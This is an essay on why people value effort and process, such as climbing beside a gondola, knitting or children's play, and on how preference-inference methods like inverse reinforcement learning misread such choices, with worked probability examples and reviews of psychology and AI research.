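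MacIntyre reserves the word "practice" for activities complex enough to have their own standards of excellence, so chess and architecture are practices but tic-tac-toe and bricklaying are not. Newcomers have to accept those standards and learn from people who already meet them. A player who values chess as a practice will therefore often welcome help that someone who wants to succeed alone would refuse, such as a strong player's explanation of why a move was bad. That explanation helps her play chess better, which a program doesn't do if it chooses her moves for her.

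### Having made it oneself

Some people mainly want to have made the thing themselves, and this doesn't require the work to be very hard. When instant cake mixes appeared in the 1950s, many American housewives thought they made baking too easy, so manufacturers changed the recipe to require the cook to add an egg. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) retells this story but notes that there were probably several reasons why the mixes then sold better.

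Their own experiments measured what people will pay for things they have put together. In one, 52 participants either assembled a plain storage box or inspected an assembled one, and then bid for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding less than they thought it was worth. Builders bid 78 cents on average, compared with 48 cents for those who only inspected the box.

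In another experiment, people who had folded an origami crane or frog bid 23 cents for it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same origami and 27 cents for pieces by experts. The researchers asked 14 more people to fold cranes. These people bid 19 cents for their own cranes and guessed that the average student would bid 21. They seem to have bid that much because they thought their cranes were good, not because they were proud of having made them.

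Norton and colleagues also found that finishing matters. In an experiment with small Lego sets, builders bid 84 cents for their own set and 42 cents for their partner's. Among participants who built a set and then took it apart, the bids were 43 and 29 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the last experiment, people who completed a storage box bid $1.46, while those who had to stop two steps from the end bid 59 cents, although they had all the remaining parts. An assistant that finishes someone's project might therefore take away much of what the person was about to gain. None of the experiments tested this directly, however, and the lower bids for unfinished boxes may partly reflect that they were less useful.

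These were small experiments. In *When labor leads to persuasion*, Pelled (2023) combined 45 studies and found that making something raised its value to the maker by 0.57 standard deviations on average. Correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished lowered the estimate to 0.38. The effect was larger in studies where participants felt more strongly that the product was theirs, and *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) also identifies this feeling of ownership as the mechanism. In Pelled's analysis, the effect was strongest, at 0.75, for physical objects that people assembled without customizing them. For digital products assembled the same way, it was 0.29 and not clearly different from zero.

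People can feel attached to something they made without putting a higher price on it. In a preregistered experiment, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022, *MyPortfolio*) asked participants to build a financial portfolio. Building it made them more attached to it but did not change how they valued or traded it. A method that relied only on prices could therefore miss this attachment.

### Do people value the effort itself?

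Participants in the assembly experiments worked because a researcher asked them to. The results show that work can make its product more valuable, but not that anyone would choose to do the work. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, separate these possibilities with a formula for the expected value of making an effort, which in simplified form is:

EV(effort) = Σ P(outcome | effort) · V(outcome) + V(effort)

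The sum adds up the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. V(effort) is any reward from the effort itself minus the burden of making it, and an outcome-only model includes only the burden. Effort can add value through either term. It may amplify the value of each outcome in proportion to the effort, making success better and failure worse. Or it may be rewarding in itself, whether or not the person succeeds. Suppose bad weather forces a climber to turn back after six hours. If effort only amplifies the outcome, the six hours make the day worse, but if she values the effort itself, it may still have been a good day.

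Inzlicht and colleagues say that there is more evidence for the first possibility than for the second. Some of the evidence that people value effort itself is anecdotal, such as mountaineers' accounts of why they climb. In more rigorous experiments on learned industriousness, students and children rewarded for demanding mental tasks later worked harder and longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones. The usual explanation is that effort becomes rewarding after it has led to a reward often enough. *The pleasure of effort* describes newer experiments that rewarded people for how hard their cardiovascular system was working, regardless of how well they did. Afterwards, they were more willing to take on effort. But it is not clear how easily people can learn to value effort. According to *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, two months of physical training did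 not make students value effort more or become more willing to exert it.

People may also find effort worthwhile without enjoying it. *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,569 participants. In the first, 1,145 people rated effortful leisure activities as more meaningful but less enjoyable than easier ones. A recommendation system that learned only from enjoyment ratings would steer people away from activities they find meaningful. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, which draws on five studies with 3,323 participants, finds that some people tend to get more meaning from effort than others and that this tendency is stable over time, so someone's past hobbies may be a fairly good guide to how much meaning they get from effort.

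Other psychologists think there is no paradox to explain. Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion* presents a 2026 critique by Nathalie André, Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who argue that effort is a neutral cost, like money, and that people only dislike wasting it. They point out that people prefer the easiest option only when the rewards are exactly equal, and that six-year-olds smile more after succeeding at a difficult task than an easy one. Inzlicht and colleagues cite evidence that effortful tasks activate a muscle used in frowning and that people report stress and frustration while doing them. *Effort paradox redux*, by Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, still describes effort as both costly and valued. The children's smiles fit either view, since success could feel better because the task was unpleasant. An assistant doesn't need to settle this question,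 because on either view the person walking past the gondola must be getting something in return for the effort, and the assistant still has to find out what.

A finding about charity suggests that even offering help could do harm. People give more to a cause when they have to run five miles for it than when they attend a picnic, but they are less willing to join the run if they can see an effortless way to raise money for the same cause. Inzlicht and colleagues think that effort feels meaningless when there is an obvious way to avoid it. If so, offering a walker a gondola ticket might make the climb feel less meaningful even if they decline. This can't be true of everyone, though, because many people happily walk up mountains where they can see a gondola.

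### Absorption and learning

Psychologists call the pleasure of being fully immersed in a demanding activity "flow". A person who wants this may not care much which activity provides it. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people sometimes take on harder tasks to escape boredom, but that another easy task with more frequent rewards might work as well. Someone who knits for absorption might therefore be happy with a jigsaw puzzle, but a puzzle wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to have made a sweater.

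Hidden help also shows the difference between wanting absorption and wanting achievement. Suppose a crossword app secretly swaps in easier clues whenever the solver slows down. Her afternoon may be just as absorbing, perhaps even better, but she hasn't solved the puzzle she thinks she has. If she only wanted to be absorbed, she would have little to complain about, but if she wanted the achievement, she would be in a milder version of the experience machine. She would seem equally satisfied with the app in both cases, at least until she found out.

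A learner has a more practical reason to want difficulty. *Against frictionless AI* summarizes research in which people understand and remember material better when they have to struggle to recall and reorganize it, and warns that AI systems remove this struggle when they supply ready-made solutions. A hint that leaves the learner something to work out can therefore be better than an answer. But she wants the difficulty only if it helps her learn, so she would gladly swap an exercise for one that taught the same skill in half the time.

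### Suits's utopia and the value of the product

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a utopia where people can have whatever they need without working for it. He argues that they would spend their lives mainly playing games, and that game-playing is therefore the highest intrinsic good. Farming and medicine could continue, but only as games, because nobody would need the farmers or the doctors.

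Hurka accepts that playing games is good in itself but not that it is the supreme good. He argues that if two activities are equally complex and difficult, the one that also produces something good is better in itself. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends their life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of their work, their life has gone better than if the city is lost. In Suits's utopia, a doctor could follow all the same procedures as a doctor today but would miss the value of actually curing someone, because pushing a button would cure the patient anyway. Hurka allows that the utopia might still be better overall than a world with real diseases.

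People value crafts for both the difficult process and the useful product. A woman knitting a sweater for her grandson may want both to knit it and to keep him warm. She will probably accept help that a crossword solver would refuse, such as a hint that saves a botched sleeve, because he has to wear the sweater. She may also feel differently about the work than she would if the sweater were for herself. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that hard work made people respond more strongly to a large reward for themselves but less strongly to one for another person. That other person was another participant in the experiment, so the finding may not apply to a grandson.

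She could buy a warm sweater in a shop, so her position is already a little like that of the utopian doctor. But she may want to give him one she made herself. If so, her having made it is part of the present, and a machine could spoil that by knitting the whole sweater, even perfectly. She might still welcome its help with the second sleeve if his birthday is tomorrow.

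## What standard methods conclude from an inefficient choice

A few numbers show how a standard method misreads the walker beside the gondola. Suppose that being at the summit is worth V to the walker, that the gondola costs 1 and that climbing costs 6. The costs stand for time and effort and leave out the fare. An outcome-only model then gives the gondola a utility of V − 1 and the climb a utility of V − 6. With β at 1, the noisy-choice model gives the climb this probability:

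P(climb) = exp(V − 6) / (exp(V − 6) + exp(V − 1)) = 1 / (1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.7%

V cancels out because both routes end at the summit. The model therefore predicts that a person will choose the path about once in 150 times, whether they have dreamed of this summit for years or only mildly like the view.

Recent models of how people understand each other's actions also treat effort as a cost. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, describe a model that simulates a person's body and the objects around it to interpret actions such as stacking blocks or crossing an obstacle course. The reward is the final arrangement the person must reach. The probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost, which is the kinetic energy of the movements. This model matched people's judgments better than several alternatives, including a version of ChatGPT.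 The researchers also tried other measures, such as the length of the plan, but these were all costs too. The model in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* likewise subtracts effort from reward. Neither model could represent a child who stacks blocks the hard way because it is more fun.

### Ten climbs in a row

One climb might be an accident, so suppose the assistant sees the walker pass the gondola and climb on ten separate days. If it does not know β, it can choose the value that makes this record most probable. The probability of one climb is 1 / (1 + e^(5β)), and the probability of ten is that number to the tenth power. This probability is highest when β is 0, where the walker is equally likely to climb or ride and ten climbs in a row have a probability of about 0.1 percent. At β = 1 the probability would be about 2 in 10²². The assistant therefore concludes that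 the walker is choosing at random, even though the walker made the same choice every day.

Someone who climbed on only one day in ten would get a β of about 0.44, but anyone who climbs at least half the time gets 0. The model therefore can't distinguish a person who always climbs from one who decides by coin toss, and it gives both a 50% chance of taking the gondola tomorrow. At β = 0, the choices also provide no information about V. The gondola's outcome-only utility is still 5 points higher, so the assistant might reasonably book a ticket for the climber, whom it judges to be bad at choosing. Steinhardt and Evans found much the same with Alice the procrastinator, whose whole record their standard model attributed to noise.

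A low β could instead be a sign that the model is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. Distance from the table is not on the robot's list of things people might care about, so every hypothesis explains the push badly and the estimated β is low for all of them. The robot treats this as evidence that its list is incomplete. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops updating its reward function and tries to learn a new feature when its estimate of β falls below a threshold.

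This would be the right response to the ten climbs. But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the warning can fail when the robot has a wrong hypothesis that explains the person's behaviour fairly well. An assistant that doesn't know about the gondola has a hypothesis of this kind.

### Leaving out the gondola

If the gondola is missing from the assistant's map, the walker seems to have two options, climbing for V − 6 or staying at home for 0. Suppose the summit is really worth 2 to this walker and the climb itself is worth 8. A day on the path is then worth 2 + 8 − 6 = 4, and with β = 1 the walker will go out on about 98 percent of days. An outcome-only model can explain this only by raising V. It fits best when V − 6 = 4, so its estimate of the summit's value is 10, which includes the 8 that really comes from the climb.

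The fit is excellent and β looks normal, so the assistant has no sign of its mistake. If it later finds out about the gondola, it will value the ride at 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 4 for the climb, and strongly recommend the ride, which is worth only 1 to the walker. The estimate is even worse if the record contains ten climbs and no days at home. A higher V then always makes the record more probable, so only the assistant's prior beliefs keep the estimate finite.

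*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. The opposite mistake is to assume that people had options they lacked. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

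Freedman and her co-authors tested both mistakes with simulated humans on small grids that contained a goal and some lava. Robots that left out options the human had tended to become too confident about what the human wanted, while those that added options the human lacked tended to be too unsure. In the median case the error did not make the robot act worse. In the most harmful cases, though, the human's choice could look like the worst possible one for what they really wanted, and the robot would then learn something close to the opposite.

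### Giving the climb a value of its own

Adding a process value of 8 to the first calculation raises the utility of climbing to V − 6 + 8 = V + 2, which is 3 more than the gondola's. The probability of climbing rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95 percent, and the probability of ten climbs in a row rises to about 62 percent. A walker who had ruled the gondola out would behave the same way.

The ten climbs do not show that the process value is 8, though. Climbing is the better option at any value above 5, and a value of 20 would fit the record even better. We also cannot separate the process value from β using this record, because the prediction depends only on β × (process value − 5). This equals 3 when β is 1 and the process value is 8, but also when β is 3 and the process value is 6, or when β is 0.5 and the process value is 11.

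*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that researchers can estimate β only if they already know some reward to calibrate it against. The fixed costs of 1 and 6 were enough when the model had no process value, but not when the process value is also unknown. If the assistant has to guess β, it should avoid guessing too high, because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful. With a high β, the assistant would treat a single careless turn up the path as strong evidence that the person loves climbing.

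### Other reasons to take the path

Process value is only one explanation for the ten climbs:

- The person has no money for a ticket.
- They don't know about the gondola, or think it is closed.
- They walk out of habit, or because of a bias in how they plan.
- They are practising for something later, such as a race.
- They value the climb itself.

An observer who infers process value too readily will also make mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A method that assumes the person knew it was closed might infer that they wanted a walk, when they actually wanted a drink.

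Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a method for inferring preferences that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that makes a pleasure especially hard to resist when it is close. Their characters walk around a map that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One character takes a long route to the vegetarian café instead of a shorter one past a donut shop. The character may be avoiding temptation, or may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The method assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs, bias and random error in choices.

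In another test, the character ate donuts in two of three episodes and took the long route to the café in the other. The method put the probability that the character preferred the café at 59 percent, because the detour suggested that the character was guarding against temptation. A model without this bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 percent thought the character preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this only weakly supports the method's answer.

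Evans and colleagues attached rewards only to the restaurants, so their method could not infer that the character liked walking. In a pilot study, a preference for a longer walk was one of the most common explanations people gave for the detour, although participants in the main experiment found avoiding temptation more plausible.

Habit is harder to distinguish from process value. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as a fast, automatic system and a slower, deliberate one that incurs a penalty whenever it overrides the first. In the paper's example, the automatic system favors eating a donut, while the deliberate system favors sticking to a diet.

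The same model can describe a walker who climbs out of habit. On reflection this person would prefer the gondola by 5 points, but having to override the habit subtracts 8 from the gondola's value when they choose. The gondola is then worth V − 1 − 8 = V − 9, which is 3 less than the climb. They therefore climb 95 percent of the time, the same figure as with a process value of 8. Peysakhovich assumes that the deliberate system's goals are the person's true goals, in which case this walker would be better off in the gondola. He shows that a method that treats such people as fully rational can recommend changes that make them worse off.

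The walker may also be new to the mountain. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated agents that were still learning their way around a small grid. An observer started by giving each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4 percent. If it assumed the learner's behaviour had already settled, its probability for the right one was barely higher after 181 attempts by the learner. The learner's earliest attempts were the most misleading.

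But an observer who allows for learning can sometimes find out more from a beginner than from an expert. Giles and Chan imagine a choice between two actions, each of which leads to an apple or a banana. If both fruits are equally likely whatever the agent does, an expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so their choice reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets a banana and repeats the same action shows that they like bananas. Similarly, someone who rides the gondola on their first visit and walks on every later one at least knows that the gondola exists. But the simulated agents' preferences were fixed. A real person may start climbing to save money and come to love it, much as MacIntyre hopes the child playing for candy will come to love chess.

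### Offering a free ride

The assistant could distinguish between some of these explanations by offering the walker a free ticket and explaining where the station is, when the next cabin leaves and where it goes. Offering a free harvester might similarly distinguish between Hurka's two farmers.

Suppose the assistant initially assigns a probability of 30 percent each to lack of money, lack of information and process value, and 10 percent to random choice. The time and effort of each route stay the same. A person who only lacked money or information now has a 0.7 percent chance of refusing, while a person with a process value of 8 has a 95 percent chance.

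| Why the person was walking | Before the offer | Chance of refusing | After a refusal | After an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No money** | 30% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 45% |
| **Did not know about the gondola** | 30% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 45% |
| **Process value of 8** | 30% | 95% | 84% | 2% |
| **Random choice** | 10% | 50% | 15% | 8% |

To get the figures for a refusal, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the chance of refusing. This gives about 0.286 for process value, 0.05 for random choice and 0.002 for each of the others, or 0.34 in total. Process value accounts for 84 percent of that total.

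Random choice loses less probability than poverty or ignorance because a walker choosing at random would refuse half the time. If the walker also refuses on a second day, the probability of process value rises to 92 percent and that of random choice falls to 8 percent. A third refusal would change them to 95 and 5 percent.

These figures also hold only if the walker believes the offer. Many people would suspect that a free ticket from an app comes with a subscription. If half of those who lacked money or information refused out of distrust, a refusal would raise the probability that the walker values the process only to 45 percent.

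### What a refusal cannot separate

The table leaves out habit and practice, which are covered later. Suppose half of the 30 percent given to process value belongs to people training for fitness, and the workout from the climb is worth 8 to them. They would refuse the free ride 95 percent of the time, as often as people who love climbing. A refusal raises the probability of each explanation from 15 to 42 percent. Further refusals will rule out random choice but will never make one of these two explanations more likely than the other.

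*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that applies to any such case. The proof starts with two possible worlds that would produce the same records but have different best actions. A procedure that relies only on the records must behave the same way in both. Its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 100 percent, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time, however many records of the same kind it has.

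A different offer could help distinguish the two explanations. The assistant might suggest taking the gondola and then using an exercise machine that gives the same workout but subtracts 3 from the plan's value. For someone in training, this plan is worth V − 1 − 3 + 8 = V + 4, which is 2 more than the climb, so they would accept about 88 percent of the time. A person who loves climbing gets only V − 4 and would almost never accept. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, one refusal would make it 89 percent likely that the person loves climbing. But the assistant has to think of fitness as a possible motive before it can design this offer, and the offer would not identify someone who was practising for an expedition on rough ground.

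A longer record might also show why the person made the climbs, if it includes the event they were preparing for. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available data consists of short snapshots of many people, not long histories of a few. Even the long histories have gaps. A company may have a record of a student reading course notes every day but no record of the exam, and a phone could record every training climb but not the race.

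The details of the behaviour could reveal its purpose, since a person in training may time each climb or carry a heavy pack. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable to hope for, but they are cautious because simple models that leave out the reasons behind behaviour sometimes predict it better than models that include them. They cite older research on language, in which programs that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better than programs that used its grammatical structure. A method could similarly become very good at predicting when someone will climb without identifying why.

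### Preferences and irrationality

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a formula that covers process value, habit and ignorance together. Xing is concerned with people who compare answers from AI systems, but the formula also works for the path and the gondola:

log-odds of climbing = default + attention × (value of climb − value of gondola)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of climbing and the probability of not climbing, so log-odds of 3 correspond to about a 95 percent chance of climbing. The default is a tendency to climb regardless of what either option is worth. Attention measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice.

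| Explanation | Default | Attention | Climb minus gondola | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Process value of 8** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Habit** | 8 | 1 | −5 | 3 |
| **Never noticed the gondola** | 3 | 0 | −5 | 3 |

All three people climb equally often, but the gondola would be worse for the first and better for the other two. Xing proves that for any values an observer assumes, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choices exactly. Neither more observations of the same choices nor a larger model can therefore determine which values a person holds. A clear explanation of the free ride can expose ignorance because it increases attention, but it need not change the default, so a person may keep climbing out of habit.

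*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and every possible reward function is compatible with it, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour the observer saw. With that planner, the walker could love the summit, hate it or not care. No course of action is safe for an assistant either, because under some reward function its loss will be at least half of the largest possible loss.

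Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out such absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. On this measure, some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that the person finds whatever they do rewarding.

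Any sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the reward function is reversed and the planner reliably picks the worst action instead of the best. A walker who loves climbing and chooses well behaves exactly like one who hates climbing and always chooses badly. In the noisy-choice model, the opposite explanation changes the signs of both β and U, which leaves their product the same. Researchers exclude it by requiring β to be at least 0, a sensible assumption that does not come from observing behaviour. Without that assumption, an outcome-only model could explain the ten climbs as an attempt to waste effort.

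The result about simplicity is less certain than the one about compatibility. It depends on the programming language, since a language could be designed to make the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even so, they seem right to conclude that methods need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

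Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. These errors matter a great deal if an assistant can buy gondola tickets for the walker, though they need not matter if a robot only has to imitate the walker, because it will go up the path whatever reward function it infers. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments in which the errors shrank as the model of human behaviour became more accurate. Allowing for one more bias, or for process value, can therefore be worthwhile even if the model is still wrong in other ways.

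People face the same problem whenever they judge what someone else wants, and they often agree on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

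## How people recognise that the doing is the point

People usually assume that someone they are watching is acting efficiently, and they seem to do this before they can talk. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes infants who repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to approach a large circle. After the rectangle disappeared, the infants looked longer when the small circle made the familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. Csibra and Gergely call the underlying assumption the principle of rational action, which holds that a goal explains an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances.

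The expectation that actions will be efficient can be strong. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, cites an experiment in which infants aged six to eight months saw two ways of reaching for an object. One involved moving other objects for no reason, and the other involved an arm that bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. The infants looked longer at the reach with the unnecessary movements than at the impossible one.

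### Cost as a sign of value

Infants also use the principle to work out how much someone wants a thing. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants an animated character with two companions. The character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the first companion, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the second. It approached each companion equally often, so only the effort differed. Then both companions stood at the same distance on level ground, and the character chose between them.

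Across three experiments, the infants looked for about 27 seconds on average when the character chose the companion it had worked less to reach, and about 22 seconds when it chose the other. The second and third experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps, so the infants were not simply responding to height. Liu and colleagues explain the results as inverse planning with an outcome-only model, and such a model worked well for the infants here.

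By about 13 months, infants also consider danger when judging how much someone wants something. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) had a character make identical jumps over trenches of different depths to reach its companions. The 13-month-olds expected it to prefer the companion for whom it had risked a longer fall, though ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently on such tasks. The mountaineers in the interview study said that most of their satisfaction came from things other than the summit, although the same reasoning would suggest that they want the summit very badly.

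The character in these films had only one way to reach each companion, so the effort it accepted was a fair guide to how much it valued the companion. When a gondola runs beside the path up a mountain, climbing is no longer a guide to how much a person wants to reach the summit, because wanting it more gives them no extra reason to climb rather than ride. Some infants may see no goal in such a climb, while adults usually keep looking for an explanation. The review cites studies suggesting that inefficiency can stop infants between 7 and 12 months from treating an action as directed at a goal.

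### When no outside goal fits

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed adults a cartoon figure who alternately jumped and slid to the left or right. For some participants, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so he appeared to fetch a ball with each jump and put it in the matching box with each slide. All 26 said that he intended to sort the balls. Another 102 people saw the same movements in an empty scene, and 50 of them said that he intended to make the movements. A few others thought he was dancing, exercising or entertaining someone, and only two said he had no intention.

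However, 33 of the 102 supplied an outside goal that the film did not show, suggesting that Tim was reaching for something overhead or trying to see past a crowd. These guesses resemble infants' inference that there is a hidden obstacle when someone takes a detour, and the guess that the gondola must be out of order.

Participants then watched Tim make one more move. When there were balls, the last one belonged in the left box, so Tim had to stop alternating sides to finish sorting. Of the 26 people who had seen the balls, 24 gave answers that fitted sorting. In the empty scene, 36 of the 43 people who had named only the movements as the goal expected the pattern to continue. Of the 26 who had named only an outside goal, 15 did, which is about what guessing would produce. These two groups had watched the same film but predicted Tim's next move differently, and they would presumably have helped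 him differently too. Someone who thinks Tim is sorting might put the last ball away for him, but that wouldn't help him if he is dancing.

Schachner and Carey also tested whether people described the movements only because they had nothing better to say. They made a version of the film in which Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who saw it named the movements as his intention, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself. The researchers also asked all 60 what Tim was keeping secret, a question with no answer in the film. Nobody said the movements were the secret, and most people said that they did not know or that there was no secret.

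In a final experiment, Tim held a star, and a box with a star on it stood across the room. When he only jumped towards the box, nobody thought the jumping was the point. When he jumped towards it and then away again, 10 of 30 people did. Extra trips back and forth made little difference (12, 13 and 10 of 30 people in the three longer versions), so one unexplained retreat was apparently enough for those who were going to be persuaded. In each version with a retreat, between 12 and 16 people still named a goal beyond the jumping itself, and some explained the retreat by saying, for example, that Tim was nervous about the box.

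### Why movement is a last resort

Schachner and Carey use Bayes' rule to explain why people prefer to explain actions by outside goals. Suppose a computer that produces either only even numbers or only powers of two gives 16 and then 64. Both rules allow this, but it would be more of a coincidence under the first. If the computer picks at random from 1 to 100, it can choose from 50 even numbers but only 7 powers of two, so the probability of 16 followed by 64 is 1 in 2,500 under the first rule and 1 in 49 under the second.

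The general idea that someone just wants to move is like the rule about even numbers, because it allows any movement. An observer can be more precise by naming a particular sequence, such as jump, slide left, jump, slide right, but there are so many possible sequences that each starts with a very low probability. Suppose movement goals as a group have a prior probability of 20 percent, divided equally among 1,000 sequences, so that each gets 0.02 percent. If sorting balls has a prior probability of 2 percent and predicts Tim's movements equally well, it is 100 times more probable than the correct sequence. Without the balls, sorting can't explain his movements, and the movement goal may become the more likely explanation.

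A machine should probably be reluctant in the same way. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations was that a person finds whatever they do rewarding, and an observer who turned to process value too quickly would end up close to it. But a cautious observer will also miss process value whenever the process a person enjoys is the efficient one. For example, if someone who loves cooking lives an hour from the nearest restaurant, they will seem to cook only because they are hungry.

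Tim's movements also differ from a climb in that they reached no outside end, such as a summit. Dancers have no such end either, but a game in Suits's sense has a prelusory goal, which players care about while they play. Schachner and Carey expect observers to see two goals, the movements and the end, when an action reaches an outside end in a clearly inefficient way, but they did not test this.

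One of the infant studies they cite makes the idea look less certain. Infants watched someone hop a toy mouse across a table, and they copied the hopping much more often when the mouse stopped at an empty spot than when it went into a little house. When there was a house, the infants often treated the hopping as incidental, even though it wasn't the easiest way to get the mouse inside. An observer who did the same with the walker would treat the climb as incidental to reaching the summit.

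### Children who choose the harder way

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, studied actions that achieve an external goal. They told 24 children, most of them preschoolers, three stories about two characters with the same task, and asked which character was playing. In one story, one character picked up sticks from the ground for a campfire while the other jumped for sticks in a tree. In another, one ran straight to a box to fetch a key and the other hopped there in a spiral. The last story showed two lift panels, one with a single button lit and the other with fifteen.

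Fourteen children chose the inefficient character every time, and nine did so in two stories out of three. But the experimenter had said that one character in each pair would be playing, so the children had to pick one. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that if asked a different question, the children might equally have picked the inefficient character as the naughty or silly one. Jumping and spiralling are also more eye-catching than walking, and the experimenter knew which answer she hoped for.

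Children's own behaviour is better evidence. In the second experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds each fetched pencils in one room and stickers in another. Some pencils stood in a cup on a low desk, and others hung on the wall where the children had to stretch or jump for them. The stickers were in a box at the centre of a spiral marked on the carpet, which a child could either follow or walk straight across. The experimenter asked for help getting the object in one room and suggested playing a game to get it in the other. When they were helping, 31 of the 38 children took the easy way, but when they were playing, 25 took a harder one.

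The difference was clear for the stickers, where 12 of 19 children took a harder route in play and none of 19 did when helping. For the pencils, 13 of 19 took a harder route in play and 7 of 19 did when helping, a difference that could be due to chance. The wall pencils may simply have been more interesting.

Children might also be more efficient for other people than for themselves, so in the third experiment they wanted the object for their own fun. A ball for a ramp toy was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. Finding it takes 4.25 openings on average if you start with the single drawer and 9.75 if you start with the twelve. In a similar task, children looked for the button that would play music and make a puppet dance, on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Each child did one of these tasks with a practical purpose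 and then the other as a game of hide-and-seek.

| Task and age | Harder option, practical purpose | Harder option, play |
|---|---|---|
| **Pencils and stickers, ages 4–5** | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| **Drawers and buttons, ages 4–5** | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| **Same tasks repeated, ages 4–5** | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| **Same tasks repeated, age 3** | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

Most of the older children knew which search would be easier. Before they searched in the game, the experimenter asked where it would be easier to look if they really wanted to find the object. In the two older groups, 29 of 40 and 30 of 40 children correctly named the smaller set, including most of those who had just chosen the larger one. Only 12 of the 29 three-year-olds named the smaller set, so their preference for the larger one may have had nothing to do with difficulty.

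In the practical trial, the ball was already hidden in the room, but in the play trial the experimenter asked where the child wanted to play before the search began, so the child was not quite choosing between two routes to the same ball. Hide-and-seek with one drawer is barely a game, much like Suits's golf with a homing device, and a child could reject it for that reason without liking long searches in general. Chu and Schulz remark that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for pleasure, and suggest that children may enjoy choosing the effort more than the effort itself.

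### Efficient within adopted constraints

Most of the children who chose a harder way then followed it efficiently. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who did not go directly to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral. In the search experiments, 18 of the 22 children who needed more than one press on the eight-button toy tried the buttons in order around the circle. (The camera angle hid too much of the twelve drawers to check those searches.) Chu and Schulz call such behaviour conditionally efficient because the child, like Suits's golfer, adopts a constraint and then acts efficiently within it.

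A machine can look for behaviour that is inefficient at reaching the obvious goal but efficient within some narrower set of means. People who value the process will often behave this way, whereas someone who is confused or choosing at random should be inefficient in both respects.

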